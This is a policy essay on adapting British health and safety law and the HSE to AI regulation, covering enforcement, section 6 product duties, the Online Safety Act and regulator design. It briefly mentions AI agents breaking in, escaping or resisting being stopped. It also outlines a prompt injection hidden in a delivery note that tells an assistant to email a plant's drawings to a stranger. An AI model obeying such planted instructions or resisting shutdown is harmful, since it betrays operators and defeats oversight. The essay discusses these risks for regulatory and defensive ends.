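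But by 20 July the attack had been over for a week, so the notice could only have prevented another one. Notices are also too slow to stop an explosion, so the HSE makes companies install equipment that shuts the process down automatically. An AI regulator would have to rely on developers' own monitors to stop an agent within seconds, and use notices to keep it stopped.

Formal investigations are slower still. In 2025/26 the HSE completed 95 per cent of its non-fatal investigations within a year of the incident, beating its target. A developer could replace its best model more than once in that time. Sentencing after a workplace death took an average of three years and four months, according to figures Construction Enquirer reported in 2017. A court could still punish an AI company by then, but the technology in the case would be obsolete.

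### Who would judge the danger?

The HSE's board discussed its inspectors' competence in January 2026. According to the HSE's published minutes, support from its policy and science staff enables inspectors to judge how companies manage risks, including where they use AI. This is plausible for a warehouse. An inspector does not need to understand the model to ask what the scheduling software controls, whether anyone has assessed the pace of work, and how a supervisor overrides the software.

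She would need to understand much more to halt a training run. The developer could respond as Chevron did, by commissioning tests after the notice and bringing the results to the tribunal. An independent laboratory could settle Chevron's dispute, which was about the strength of some metal, but the only people able to design tests for an AI model might work for the developer or for AISI. A wrong decision could also cost the developer millions of pounds a day.

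The regulator could rely more on facts that a generalist can check, such as whether the developer kept the records it was supposed to keep, whether the person on duty could stop the agents when the inspector asked for a demonstration, and whether anyone had read last month's alerts. The missing padlock at Buncefield was a fault that a generalist inspector could have found.

### Copies that nobody can recall

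If a developer has published a model's weights, a prohibition notice can stop further downloads but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The 1974 Act also lets an inspector seize a dangerous article and destroy it to remove an immediate danger, but destroying one copy is pointless when there are thousands of others, many of them in other countries.

Asbestos has left the HSE with a similar problem. Britain banned the last common type in 1999, but many older buildings still contain it, and the law now requires whoever maintains those buildings to find and manage it. An AI law could likewise put duties on the companies that host or use a published model. This would help with law-abiding businesses but not with criminals, and unlike asbestos, the weights don't stay in one place.

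### What could Britain do about developers abroad?

The HSE can enforce the 1974 Act because building sites and factories are in Great Britain, as are their managers and usually their money. Of the four AI developers that gave evidence in October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters in California, and only Google DeepMind is based in London.

Powers over British offices would therefore matter most for Google DeepMind. Inspectors could visit without notice, interview researchers and stop work that its British staff controlled, even if the computers were abroad. At the other companies, they could interview the London staff and demand any documents those staff could open. They might learn a lot this way, but a company that disliked the attention could restrict what its London office could see, or move the work elsewhere. A court could fine the company and collect from its British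 assets, but it would struggle to punish a chief executive who stayed in California. Extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and breaking a British AI safety rule might not be a crime in America.

Powers over services would let the regulator order a company to stop offering a dangerous agent to British customers. This would protect a hospital whose own agent had begun to delete patient records, but not a hospital attacked by an agent running on a server in Texas. The second case is closer to what happened to Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test. The regulator could also order a British data centre to switch off a model running there, though the developer could probably run it somewhere else within hours.

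Britain would have more influence over what happens abroad if it set conditions on access to its market. The 1974 Act already does something like this for machinery. Anyone who imports a machine for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe, so a foreign manufacturer that cannot satisfy its British importer loses the sale. An AI law could require any developer that sells models in Britain to appoint a British company legally responsible for them, and to accept conditions on its conduct worldwide.

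How much regulation a developer would accept depends on how much the British market is worth to it. If Britain provided 3 per cent of a company's £20 billion revenue, the company would lose £600 million a year by leaving. To avoid that loss, it would probably hire a few dozen people to keep better records, but it might not delay its most important model by six months while American and Chinese rivals carried on. Like compulsory testing, the threat of losing the British market would have little effect while a company was still training a model or using it only internally.

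A duty to report incidents would be one of the easier conditions to impose. It could cover every break-in or escape by a developer's agents, wherever it happened, including incidents involving models not yet on sale. Reporting would require little more than paperwork, though the developer might dislike the publicity and would be tempted to leave things out. Britain would have some chance of discovering omissions through former employees, victims and foreign regulators. The regulator could not stop a dangerous test in San Francisco, but it could tell British hospitals and banks what to look for, and keep the model off the British market until the developer had explained what went wrong.

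## Has health and safety law already been extended to software?

The 1974 Act puts safety duties on companies that design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work, and in 2018 the government told Parliament that these duties apply to AI software. If the government was right, AI developers have been subject to a British safety law for years, but the Act's definitions leave room for doubt. The Online Safety Act 2023, Parliament's one serious attempt to write a similar duty for digital companies, was modelled on the 1974 Act but turned out very different.

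### What the government said in 2018

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets out the duties. The maker of a circular saw must, so far as is reasonably practicable, design it to be safe when someone at work sets it up, uses it, cleans it or maintains it. The maker must do whatever testing this requires, tell buyers how to use the saw safely, and warn them if a serious risk comes to light later. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover and reduce risks.

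These would be useful duties for an AI developer. If a developer found that an update had made its model misread drug doses, for example, it would have to warn the hospitals that used the model. The research duty would also require the developer to look for such faults before anyone complained.

In May 2018 Lord Stevenson of Balmacara asked whether section 6 covered AI that moves physical things, designs articles for use at work, or supports human decisions that affect people's safety, and whether testing regimes existed for each. Baroness Buscombe replied for the government that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software", as Parallel Parliament records. She said that the Act did not specify any testing regime, and that the designer, maker, importer or supplier was responsible for developing tests good enough to show that the product was safe.

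This is ordinary goal-setting regulation, but the minister's answer gave no legal reasoning and did not distinguish between the three situations. Software that moves a robot arm is part of a machine, while a program that advises a manager on staffing may only display text on a screen. A minister's answer also does not bind the courts.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which sponsors the HSE, does not seem to have taken the answer very seriously. A later question, also on Parallel Parliament, asked what testing under section 6 had shown that the AI software supplied to the department was safe. In reply, the department named no tests and said it was working closely with other parts of government, including AISI, and would work with the HSE where appropriate.

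### Is an online model an "article"?

Section 53 of the Act defines an "article for use at work" as any plant designed for people to use at work, "whether exclusively or not", or a component of such plant. Plant "includes any machinery, equipment or appliance".

Some of this wording helps the government's case. A model designed for both homes and offices could qualify, because the plant does not have to be only for work. The word "includes" leaves the list open, so a court could decide that software is equipment. It could easily treat the software inside a robot as a component. But a warehouse manager who types a question into a website gets only words back, and it is hard to describe the website as plant.

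The definition of "supply" causes more trouble, because it covers only sale, lease, hire and hire-purchase. A monthly subscription resembles hire, although the customer never takes possession of anything. Free chatbots and models that anyone can download without paying fit none of the four. The companies behind them might still owe duties as designers or manufacturers, but the HSE could not easily enforce those duties if the work was done in California.

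With physical goods, the importer fills this gap. If a firm in Coventry imports a Japanese robot, it cannot excuse a dangerous design by saying it had no control over the design. But if the same firm sends questions to a model on a server in Virginia, it is unclear whether anyone has imported anything.

The courts do not seem to have settled any of this. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases on generative AI have reached them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, looked at compensation claims rather than criminal law. It concluded that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets people claim for injuries from defective products without proving fault, usually applies only where the AI is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI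 harms*. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* says that a purely software system is unlikely to count as "goods".

The 1987 Act uses different words from section 6, so the taskforce's view does not determine what counts as an "article". But that view would give a developer a respectable defence, and judges are reluctant to extend a criminal offence beyond its wording.

The law on compensation may soon change. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes widening the definition of "product" to include AI systems and that of "supply" to include downloads. Under the proposals, a court could presume a defect if the claimant faced exceptional difficulty in proving one, unless the producer disproved it. The proposals are open for comment until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

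These proposals would not change the 1974 Act. However, Parliament amended section 6 when it passed the 1987 Act, and it could do the same again. A short amendment could state that software is an article, that online access is a form of supply, and that a British company selling access to a foreign model counts as its importer. This would do more than the 2018 answer to make section 6 enforceable.

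### When one company builds on another's model

Suppose an American developer sells access to its model to a software firm in Leeds. The firm adds its own instructions and maps, and sells warehouses an assistant that plans routes for forklift trucks. The assistant sends a truck across a busy walkway, where it hits a worker.

If section 6 applies, the Leeds firm is the designer and supplier of the assistant. The Act lets the firm rely on the developer's tests where that is reasonable. But the developer may have tested whether the model helps with weapons and hacking, and the firm could learn nothing about forklift safety from those tests.

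The developer's position is less clear, because the duties cover only matters within a person's control. The developer would argue that it did not choose the task, and the firm that it could not see inside the model. The Act also excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A developer could argue that it never considered forklifts, but that would be harder to argue if it advertises its model as useful for almost any job.

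The developer might also protect itself with a contract. Under section 6, a supplier is relieved of the design duty, as far as is reasonable, if its customer promises in writing to take specified steps to make the article safe. This makes sense when a factory orders a machine and agrees to fit its own guard, but less so when a small firm accepts a large developer's standard terms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found much the same problem elsewhere in the law. A court could at least decide that it was not reasonable for the firm to take on a risk it could not control.

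The control rule should count against the developer in one respect. A developer that runs its model online can correct or withdraw it at any time, whereas a manufacturer can't do much about a saw after it leaves the factory.

### What the HSE is doing about AI

The HSE has not pressed the broad reading of section 6. Its guide to the law on workplace products says that the section applies where more specific product safety law does not. New machinery mostly comes under separate regulations, so section 6 is left to cover dealers, second-hand sales, hired equipment and fairground rides. All the examples in the guide are physical products.

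The HSE is firmer about employers in its current statement on AI. Their risk assessments must cover any AI that affects health and safety, and should include cyber security threats, so a factory would have to consider what might happen if someone hacked its robots. The HSE hopes that, as benchmarks develop, AI risk will stop being novel and companies will manage it like any other risk.

The HSE's scientists have also studied how industry uses AI. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples from 14 industries. About 150 came from an anonymous survey, which they advertised mainly on LinkedIn in the second half of 2024, and HSE staff supplied the rest. People who answer a LinkedIn survey about AI are probably keener on it than most, so the mix of examples may not represent industry as a whole.

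A quarter of the examples were tools that write safety documents, such as risk assessments. Another 21 per cent controlled vehicles or plant, such as the system that stops a refuse lorry's bin lift when a worker is in the danger zone. About 16 per cent monitored people or workplaces, for instance with cameras that check whether drivers are tired. A third of the examples did not fit any of the main categories.

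The first group deserves most attention from a regulator, because a risk assessment is supposed to make an employer think about its own hazards. One respondent reported that GPT-4 wrote safety documents with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Managers checked the documents, and the company did not use the model for high-risk work. Another employer might be less careful, and an assessment that is 90 per cent accurate could still omit a fatal hazard. Respondents also worried about relying too much on AI and losing skills.

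Many users also did not know what type of AI they had bought. Respondents answered "don't know" to that question for nearly a quarter of the computer vision examples. These employers can watch how a camera system performs, but they depend on the supplier to know when it will fail. The uncertainty about section 6 therefore matters to ordinary employers as well as frontier developers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has supported some of the HSE's research. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that won grants of up to £200,000. One, led by the HSE's science centre and a partner, Emlyn Square, is on safe AI in "high hazard environments". This is probably the AISI-backed research on process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions at industrial plants) that the HSE describes.

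For 2026/27 the HSE plans new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. It will also work with industry on pesticide sprayers that identify their targets in real time, and study whether people in hazardous industries think less carefully when they rely on software for some of their thinking. It may set up a hub where companies can try new technology with its help. Answering a question in Parallel Parliament's *Construction and Logistics* (2026), the minister Stephen Timms said that the HSE was also contributing to international standards on how AI interacts with machinery. These plans are sensible for a workplace regulator, but none of them involves inspecting a frontier developer.

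### Harms outside the HSE's remit

The 1974 Act offers little protection against many of the harms people fear from AI, because they are not risks to health or safety. Examples include software rejecting a job applicant because of her race, helping a fraudster empty a pensioner's account or spreading lies about an election candidate.

Other harms might fall within the Act's wording but outside what the HSE enforces in practice. A company whose chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself might be in breach of section 3, the duty to the public. But Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025) records a minister explaining that the HSE does not apply the Act where a more appropriate regulator has specific responsibility. She was answering a question about sexual harassment at work, to which sections 2 and 3 could apply in principle. The HSE would probably leave the chatbot case to another body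 for the same reason. It could also argue that a model that helped with a biological weapon was a matter for the security services.

Parallel Parliament's *Broadcasting Programmes and Film* (2024) reports a May 2024 answer in which the government said it had no plans to rewrite the Act for new technology, because a goal-setting law continued to work well. That is a good reason not to add a clause on every new machine, but it doesn't help if a court decides that an online model is not an "article" under the Act.

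### Carnegie UK's case for using the 1974 Act

Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, thinks Britain should make much more use of the law it already has. It helped Lord Stevenson with his 2018 question, and in evidence to MPs four years later it complained that the answer had "languished in obscurity". Carnegie UK (2022) argued that companies using AI can impose costs on workers, customers and others, and that a duty enforced by a regulator makes companies take those costs into account. Such a duty concerns the results of a company's actions, so it need not change with the technology.

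Carnegie proposed the 1974 Act as the "baseline" for AI, with extra rules where an industry needs them. It wanted the existing regulator of each industry to stay in the lead. If regulators needed more skills because of AI, the companies they regulate should pay, or the government should pay for the regulators it funds. Carnegie also wanted the regulators to share what they learned. Companies could then no longer avoid scrutiny by claiming that AI was too novel for the ordinary rules.

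This is an argument for copying the HSE's law without creating a single AI regulator. It is persuasive for AI in a crane or a warehouse, but weaker for the developer of a general-purpose model, whom no industry's regulator supervises. The evidence dates from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and before it became common for companies to build on the same few models. Carnegie also relied on the 2018 answer for its claim that the Act "firmly applies" to AI at work. That claim is reasonably safe for an employer's use of AI, but not for the supply of a model over the internet.

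### A duty of care for social media

Carnegie had already tried to apply the 1974 model to social media. In early 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, began to argue that platforms should take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. They drew on the goal-setting approach of health and safety law, as they explained in *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019).

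Two parliamentary committees endorsed the idea, according to evidence from Carnegie UK Trust that Parliament published. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) set out the full proposal in April 2019, and the government promised a statutory duty of care the same month. Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019) praised the government's plan but noted that ministers had taken a "very broad approach" to internet harms. The trust also drafted its own law, the *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, with Ofcom in charge. It kept the draft short to avoid "a voluminous Bill of thousands of clauses".

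The Online Safety Act 2023 has more than 200 sections. Instead of one general duty, it has separate duties on illegal content, the protection of children, complaints and other matters, with different versions for search engines. Ministers had also planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, but dropped them in late 2022 after critics argued that platforms would delete lawful opinions. Health and safety law rarely has this problem, because the practices it bans, such as running a saw without a guard, are seldom protected by a right in the way that upsetting speech is.

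| | 1974 Act | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable | Take proportionate measures against specified kinds of harm |
| Effect of following the code | Helps to show compliance on the points the code covers | Counts as compliance with the duty |
| Can a company plead limited means? | No | Partly, because its size and capacity affect what is proportionate |
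| Maximum fine for a company | Unlimited | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Who pays the regulator | Mainly taxpayers | Platforms with relevant worldwide revenue of at least £250 million, unless they earn little in Britain |

### When the code becomes the duty

The most important row of the table is the second, on the legal effect of following a code. Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a platform that adopts the measures recommended in Ofcom's code counts as having complied with the duty they relate to. A code under the 1974 Act has no such effect. For example, a roofer who follows the official advice on ladders has done enough about ladders, but he still has to deal with other hazards he notices, such as a rotten beam.

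Suppose a company that runs an online game finds, in its own risk assessment, that adults are using the game's voice chat to approach children. If the code has no measure for voice chat, the company can adopt everything in the code, leave the voice chat as it is, and still count as complying.

Ofcom published its first codes on illegal content in December 2024 and on protecting children in April 2025, each with more than 40 measures. The Online Safety Act Network, which grew out of Carnegie's work, objected that the codes had turned a duty to make services safe into a list of things to do. Platforms had little reason to go beyond the list, even where they knew of a danger it didn't cover.

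Ofcom replied that the first codes were a foundation, and within months it was consulting on more measures, including some for livestreams. The Act also requires the measures in a code to be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what they involve in practice, so Ofcom could not simply tell the game to make its voice chat safe. And platforms must assess their risks properly even if they follow the code's measures. This is a fair defence of Ofcom, but not of section 49, because a longer list of measures will still have gaps, and a risk assessment is not much use if the company can ignore the results.

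An AI law should give codes the same effect as they have under the 1974 Act. A developer that followed the code would be safe on the points it covered, but would still have to act on any other serious danger it found in its own tests. Developers would probably ask for a rule like section 49, and they would have a reasonable argument, since a company ought to be able to find out whether it is breaking the law. But that rule would do more damage in AI than on social media, because nobody yet knows enough to write a complete code.

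### Enforcement, and the chatbot that did not fit

Ofcom has used its powers against companies abroad, with mixed results. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its information requests. By then 4chan had already challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay. In December Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. Frontier developers have more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, but a large maximum fine doesn't guarantee cooperation.

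Another weakness is that the Online Safety Act may not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, because it applies to search engines, pornography sites and platforms where users share content. In January 2026 Ofcom began to investigate the social network X after people used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate X because its users see each other's posts, but said it could not investigate the making of such images on the separate Grok service in the same way. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

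Woods and Perrin wanted a duty that did not depend on the technology, but Parliament attached it to particular kinds of service, and a new kind soon fell outside it. The employer's duties in the 1974 Act avoid this problem because they fall on anyone who runs a business, but section 6 does not, because it depends on what counts as an article. An AI law would be safer if it put the main duty on whoever develops or provides a system that could cause serious harm, and used narrow definitions only in the detailed rules.

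The best excuse for the Online Safety Act's caution is that it regulates speech, and that excuse is weaker for some kinds of AI. A rule about what a chatbot may say affects what people can read, so Parliament may want to specify the measures itself. But a broad duty to keep an AI agent under control would be much easier to defend where the aim is to stop it breaking into a hospital's computers, because that does not restrict anybody's speech.

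## Can one regulator cover AI in every industry?

If Parliament put a broad safety duty on everyone who develops or provides dangerous AI, it could give enforcement to a single regulator, as Robens wanted for safety at work, or leave it to the many bodies that already regulate hospitals, banks, aircraft and other sectors. The HSE is a useful test of the single regulator because it has tried to cover nearly every industry for half a century. It still inspects farms and oil platforms, but ministers have taken railways, nuclear sites and tall residential buildings away from it.

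### How the HSE covers unlike industries

A farmer and an oil company owe the same general duties under the 1974 Act, so the HSE can cover both without a separate law for each. But it needs people who understand each industry. A generalist inspector can assess an unguarded saw or a missing handrail in almost any workplace. For a problem with a boiler, she can ask one of the HSE's specialist inspectors, who include experts in pressure equipment, electricity, chemical processes and human error. Separate teams deal with offshore installations, explosives and large chemical sites. The HSE also writes guidance for particular trades, such as advice on chainsaws for forestry workers.

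This breadth means a lesson from one industry can help another. Silica dust harms people who cut worktops, make bricks or clean castings in foundries, and a scientist who works out how to measure it in one trade can use the method in the others.

The HSE shares enforcement of the Act with local councils. Regulations of 1998 divide workplaces between them, mostly according to each workplace's main activity. The council is responsible for a shop that bakes its own bread, because its main activity is selling, while the HSE is responsible for a factory that bakes for supermarkets. If builders put up scaffolding outside the shop, the HSE usually deals with the scaffolding. Where the HSE's work overlaps with that of another national regulator, such as those for aircraft and ships, the two sign an agreement on who takes the lead.

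Dividing responsibility between regulators can leave gaps. In the late 2000s many patients at Stafford Hospital suffered appalling care. Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the HSE generally left clinical care to the health regulators. But the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals in England, could not usually prosecute a hospital over a patient's death unless it had already issued a warning. Francis called this a "regulatory gap". The HSE eventually prosecuted the hospital trust over the death of Gillian Astbury, a diabetic who died in 2007 after nurses failed to give her insulin, but the court did not fine the trust until 2014. The CQC has since gained stronger powers and taken the lead on patient safety, while the HSE still protects hospital staff.

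### Why rail safety left in 2006

In July 2004 Alistair Darling, the transport secretary, decided to move rail safety to the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), which already regulated the industry's finances. His letter, in HSE's *The Department for Transport's (DfT) Rail Review* (2004), described the move as part of a wider simplification and said it "does not stem from criticism of HSE". He saw advantages in having one body with a broad view of the industry. The trade magazine RAIL has given the example of ERTMS, a signalling programme that costs billions and affects safety, efficiency and capacity.

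Railway Gazette criticised the HSE more bluntly, claiming that the Railway Inspectorate had lost expertise and respect since joining the HSE in 1990, and that a "rush to prosecute" after every accident had raised costs. In the Commons, an MP defended the HSE against the charge of "gold-plating" safety (Hansard, 2004). Bill Callaghan, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, replied to such complaints that the railways had often preferred "recalcitrance" to practices that other industries thought normal.

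Callaghan wanted safety regulation to stay independent of the industry. He had support from Lord Cullen, who had recommended after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that the HSE keep regulating rail safety. The inspectors' union warned that a body concerned with public money might compromise on safety, according to Railfuture's *Goodbye SRA*.

The record since then does not support the union's fear. From February 2007 to August 2020 no passenger died in a train collision or derailment on the main line. However, the ORR was not solely responsible, because railways had by then fitted equipment to stop trains that pass red signals, under regulations made when the HSE oversaw rail safety. *Railway safety and crime* (2006), in Rail Technology Magazine, also reported that safety was still improving in 2005, the last full year before the transfer. The ORR enforces safety law on tramways too, and in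 2016 a tram overturned in Croydon, killing seven people.

Rail is weak evidence that a general regulator does the job badly, but better evidence that several regulators can enforce the same law. The ORR enforces the main part of the 1974 Act on the railways, so train companies' duties did not have to change when their inspectors moved from the HSE to the ORR.

An AI regulator that also had to promote growth would face the conflict the union feared. On the railways, decades of accident statistics would probably expose a decline in safety. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI, so a regulator could relax its standards for years before anyone noticed.

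### Nuclear safety and the price of experts

In April 2011 the HSE moved its nuclear inspectors into a new internal agency, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which became a separate public body in April 2014. The government wanted companies to build new reactors, and the HSE had struggled to recruit enough nuclear inspectors on civil service pay. Ministers expected an independent body, funded mostly by the companies it regulated, to recruit them more easily. The ONR also brought together safety, security and checks against the diversion of nuclear material, which different offices had previously handled.

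Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether separating the ONR from the HSE made Britain safer. The effect on the speed of assessments is a little easier to judge. The HSE's inspectors began to assess the reactor design for Hinkley Point C in 2007, and the ONR finished in 2012, while it was still part of the HSE. The ONR later assessed a Japanese design and a Chinese one, and each also took about five years. Independence did not make assessment noticeably quicker, though examining a reactor may take about five years under any regulator.

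Creating a specialist regulator did not end the overlap between regulators either. In 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton complained that nuclear companies still had to satisfy several bodies, and proposed a commission to take the lead.

The HSE's difficulty with pay would be worse for AI engineers. A regulator that put them on the same pay scale as its other inspectors would lose them, and one that paid them several times as much would have to explain the difference to the rest of its staff. A separate AI regulator would avoid some of this problem.

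### Building safety after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The system for checking building work at the time often let builders choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient. Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the HSE, reviewed the system and recommended a new one for high-risk buildings. Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator in 2022 and put it inside the HSE, which had long experience of examining safety cases.

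Since October 2023 developers of tall residential buildings in England have needed the regulator's approval before they start construction, a stage known as gateway 2. The law allows 12 weeks for a decision on a new building and eight for work on an existing one, but some applicants waited up to a year, according to Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). Leaseholders had to stay in flats with dangerous cladding while they waited for permission to remove it.

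The government had brought in Andy Roe, a former London fire chief, to improve the regulator. In October 2025 he explained the delays to peers. The regulator had no complete teams of its own, so for each application it had to borrow a fire engineer, a structural engineer and a building inspector from councils and private firms. Roe compared this to managing a football team without choosing the players. The regulator gave itself six weeks to assemble each team, half the time the law allowed for the whole decision. At the time, the typical decision took 43 weeks (Industry and Regulators Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

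Some of the delay was the builders' fault. Several applications included computer models that showed smoke being pumped into fire exits. Fire Safety Matters' *Work of BSR examined by HoL Committee* reported that officials told peers half the applications for existing buildings did not meet the legal standards for fire safety. But the regulator had given builders little guidance on what it wanted. The Fire Protection Association's *BSR updates committee of the building safety regime learning curve* (2025) reported that in February 2025 the HSE admitted to "teething troubles", including problems with management oversight.

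On 27 January 2026 the government moved the Building Safety Regulator to a new body under the housing ministry. Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025) shows that ministers wanted the regulator to have a "singular focus" and clearer accountability. They also saw the move as a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. Roe said building safety had been one "agenda item" for a board with a massive range of other responsibilities.

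The figures have improved since, though decisions still take much longer than the law allows.

| Type of work | Earlier median | April to June 2026 | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 38 weeks (peak) | 22 weeks | 20 weeks | 12 weeks for new buildings |
| Replacing cladding and similar repairs | 44 weeks (November 2025) | 35 weeks | 32 weeks | 8 weeks |
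| Work inside existing buildings | Not available | 28 weeks | 30 weeks | 8 weeks |

The latest figures, in the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), do not prove that leaving the HSE helped. The regulator had set up a unit with its own experts in the summer of 2025, and in December a minister said that this unit had already cut decision times for new buildings by at least 20 weeks from the 38-week peak. That would put them at 18 weeks or less, slightly better than the median almost a year later. The early figure probably made the unit look faster than it was, since after a few months it can have finished only its quickest cases. Even so, new money, new leaders and in-house teams seem to have mattered more than the change of ministry.

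The approval rate for repairs rose from 32 per cent in November 2025 to 93 per cent a year later. Better guidance and better applications could explain the rise, but so could a more lenient regulator, and the figures don't show which.

The most useful warning for AI is that relying on borrowed experts can cause delays. A regulator that had to ask AISI to assemble a team for every new model could use up much of its time before anyone looked at the model. Britain also has only about 450 building inspectors qualified and available for the most complex work, and peers worried that ordinary housebuilding would slow down if a regulator hired more of them. AI specialists who understand both medicine and model training must be scarcer still, so a dozen regulators could not each have a good team.

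### Hazards in the model and hazards in its use

Asking whether a hazard would remain after a particular customer stopped using the model helps clarify the argument over a single AI regulator. If a bank's chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, closing the chatbot does not remove the danger, because a criminal can ask another product built on the same model. The same is true if the model can break into computers or resists attempts to stop it. The developer has the best chance of controlling these model-level hazards.

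A clinical error is usually a use-level hazard. A model might summarise medical articles well but miss the one line in a patient's notes that mentions an allergy. The danger ends if the hospital stops using the summaries and shrinks if a pharmacist checks them, but a developer in California can't arrange that check.

Some hazards depend on both the model and how it is used. A model's tendency to invent facts begins in training, but an invented fact that is harmless in a bedtime story could be fatal in a prescription. The developer can reduce this tendency, and the hospital can avoid relying on the model where an invented fact would be dangerous.

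Ritchie and colleagues also describe a more speculative hazard, at the level of the model. If most of the economy comes to depend on a handful of models, a fault in one of them could affect thousands of companies at once, as the failure of a large bank can. A regulator that looked only at hospitals would see the failures there but might not realise that banks and power companies had the same problem.

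### From the developer to a hospital and a chemical plant

A developer might sell access to its model to a software supplier in Bristol, which builds an assistant that reads long documents. A hospital could use the assistant to summarise patients' notes and suggest doses, and a chemical plant could use it to summarise maintenance records and operating instructions.

Occasionally the model confuses units. At the hospital it writes milligrams instead of micrograms, which makes a dose a thousand times too large. At the plant it writes bar instead of pounds per square inch, which makes a pressure about 14 times too high. If this happens in one document out of 10,000, a hospital that processes 500 documents a day will have an error every 20 days on average, and a plant that processes 20 will have one every 500 days. After a year without an error, the plant may conclude that the model never makes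 this mistake. If the developer's customers together process a million documents a day, there will be about 100 such errors daily, but the developer will learn of them only if customers report them or it looks for them.

Each company can do things that the others can't.

| Who | What it is best placed to do | Who could enforce this now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft, retrain it to handle units properly, warn customers before an update | No British regulator has this as its job |
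| Software supplier | Test the assistant on real notes and plant records, limit what it can open or change, pass warnings and error reports along | The medicines regulator, if the hospital version counts as a medical device; possibly the HSE for the plant version |
| Hospital | Decide which suggestions a clinician must check, train staff, report errors | The CQC for patients, the HSE for staff |
| Chemical plant | Keep the assistant away from the controls, maintain shutdown equipment that does not rely on it, cover it in the safety report | The HSE and the environment agency |

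It would be pointless to make the hospital test whether the model can help with a biological weapon, because the hospital has no weapons experts and could not retrain the model if it found a problem. It would be equally unreasonable to expect the developer to know that one ward uses its own abbreviation for a common drug.

The supplier's tests may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. The developer should therefore have to give notice of important changes and keep the old version available for a while, so that the supplier can test the new one before the hospital relies on it.

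Preventing an attack may involve the assistant's developer, its supplier and the plant that uses it. Someone could hide an instruction in a delivery note that tells the assistant to email the plant's drawings to a stranger. The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, though this will not always work. The supplier can prevent the assistant from sending email, and the plant can keep the drawings where the assistant cannot open them. If only one of the three had a duty, the other two would have less reason to take these precautions, but if all three have duties, each can blame the others after an accident, and three regulators may have to decide who was at fault.

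### The case for using existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government rejected a single AI regulator and gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The plan named the HSE as one of these regulators, Science|Business reported. The government argued that each regulator could adapt the principles to how its industry used AI, and that heavy-handed legislation could stifle innovation.

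Labour has kept much of this approach. In a June 2026 debate, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that regulators understood the risks, customers and competition in their own sectors (Hansard, 2026). In January the government had written to 19 of them to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

There is a strong argument for leaving AI in hospitals and chemical plants to the regulators that already oversee them. The HSE already knows why a plant's shutdown equipment must not depend on the computer that runs the process. A single AI regulator would have to learn this, and then learn the equivalent for aircraft, mortgages and schools. It might also contradict the HSE, leaving the plant with two conflicting sets of instructions.

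Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, opposed a single AI regulator in the same debate. He proposed a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles and weigh those principles against their duties on growth and innovation. He wanted to avoid a repeat of the Online Safety Act, which took years. The history of building safety supports his concern about speed. The new building safety regulator made its first decisions on high-rise construction more than six years after the Grenfell fire, and further delays followed.

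Principles don't make any regulator responsible for the developer. Lord Clement-Jones complained in 2023 of "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator", as Ritchie and colleagues recount. If the Bristol assistant confuses units, the CQC can tell the hospital to check doses and the HSE can tell the plant to check pressures, but neither can easily tell the developer to retrain the model. Lord Harper praised AISI for testing models, but AISI can't order a developer to do anything either.

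Existing regulators also vary in skill and powers. Mondaq reports that witnesses told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the sector approach had left some areas better regulated than others, and that people harmed by AI might not know where to complain. No regulator may clearly cover a product, or a supplier may describe it in a way that avoids the strictest regulator, such as by calling an AI assistant a "note-taking tool" in the hope of escaping the rules on medical devices.

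### The case for a regulator of models

Ritchie wants one regulator to set requirements for the most powerful models themselves, mainly because he thinks this would be more efficient. Requiring a few developers to make their models resist attempts to bypass safeguards would take less work than requiring the same of the thousands of businesses that use those models. If 5,000 businesses each spent ten days testing the safeguards, they would use 50,000 working days and still be unable to change how the developer had trained the model.

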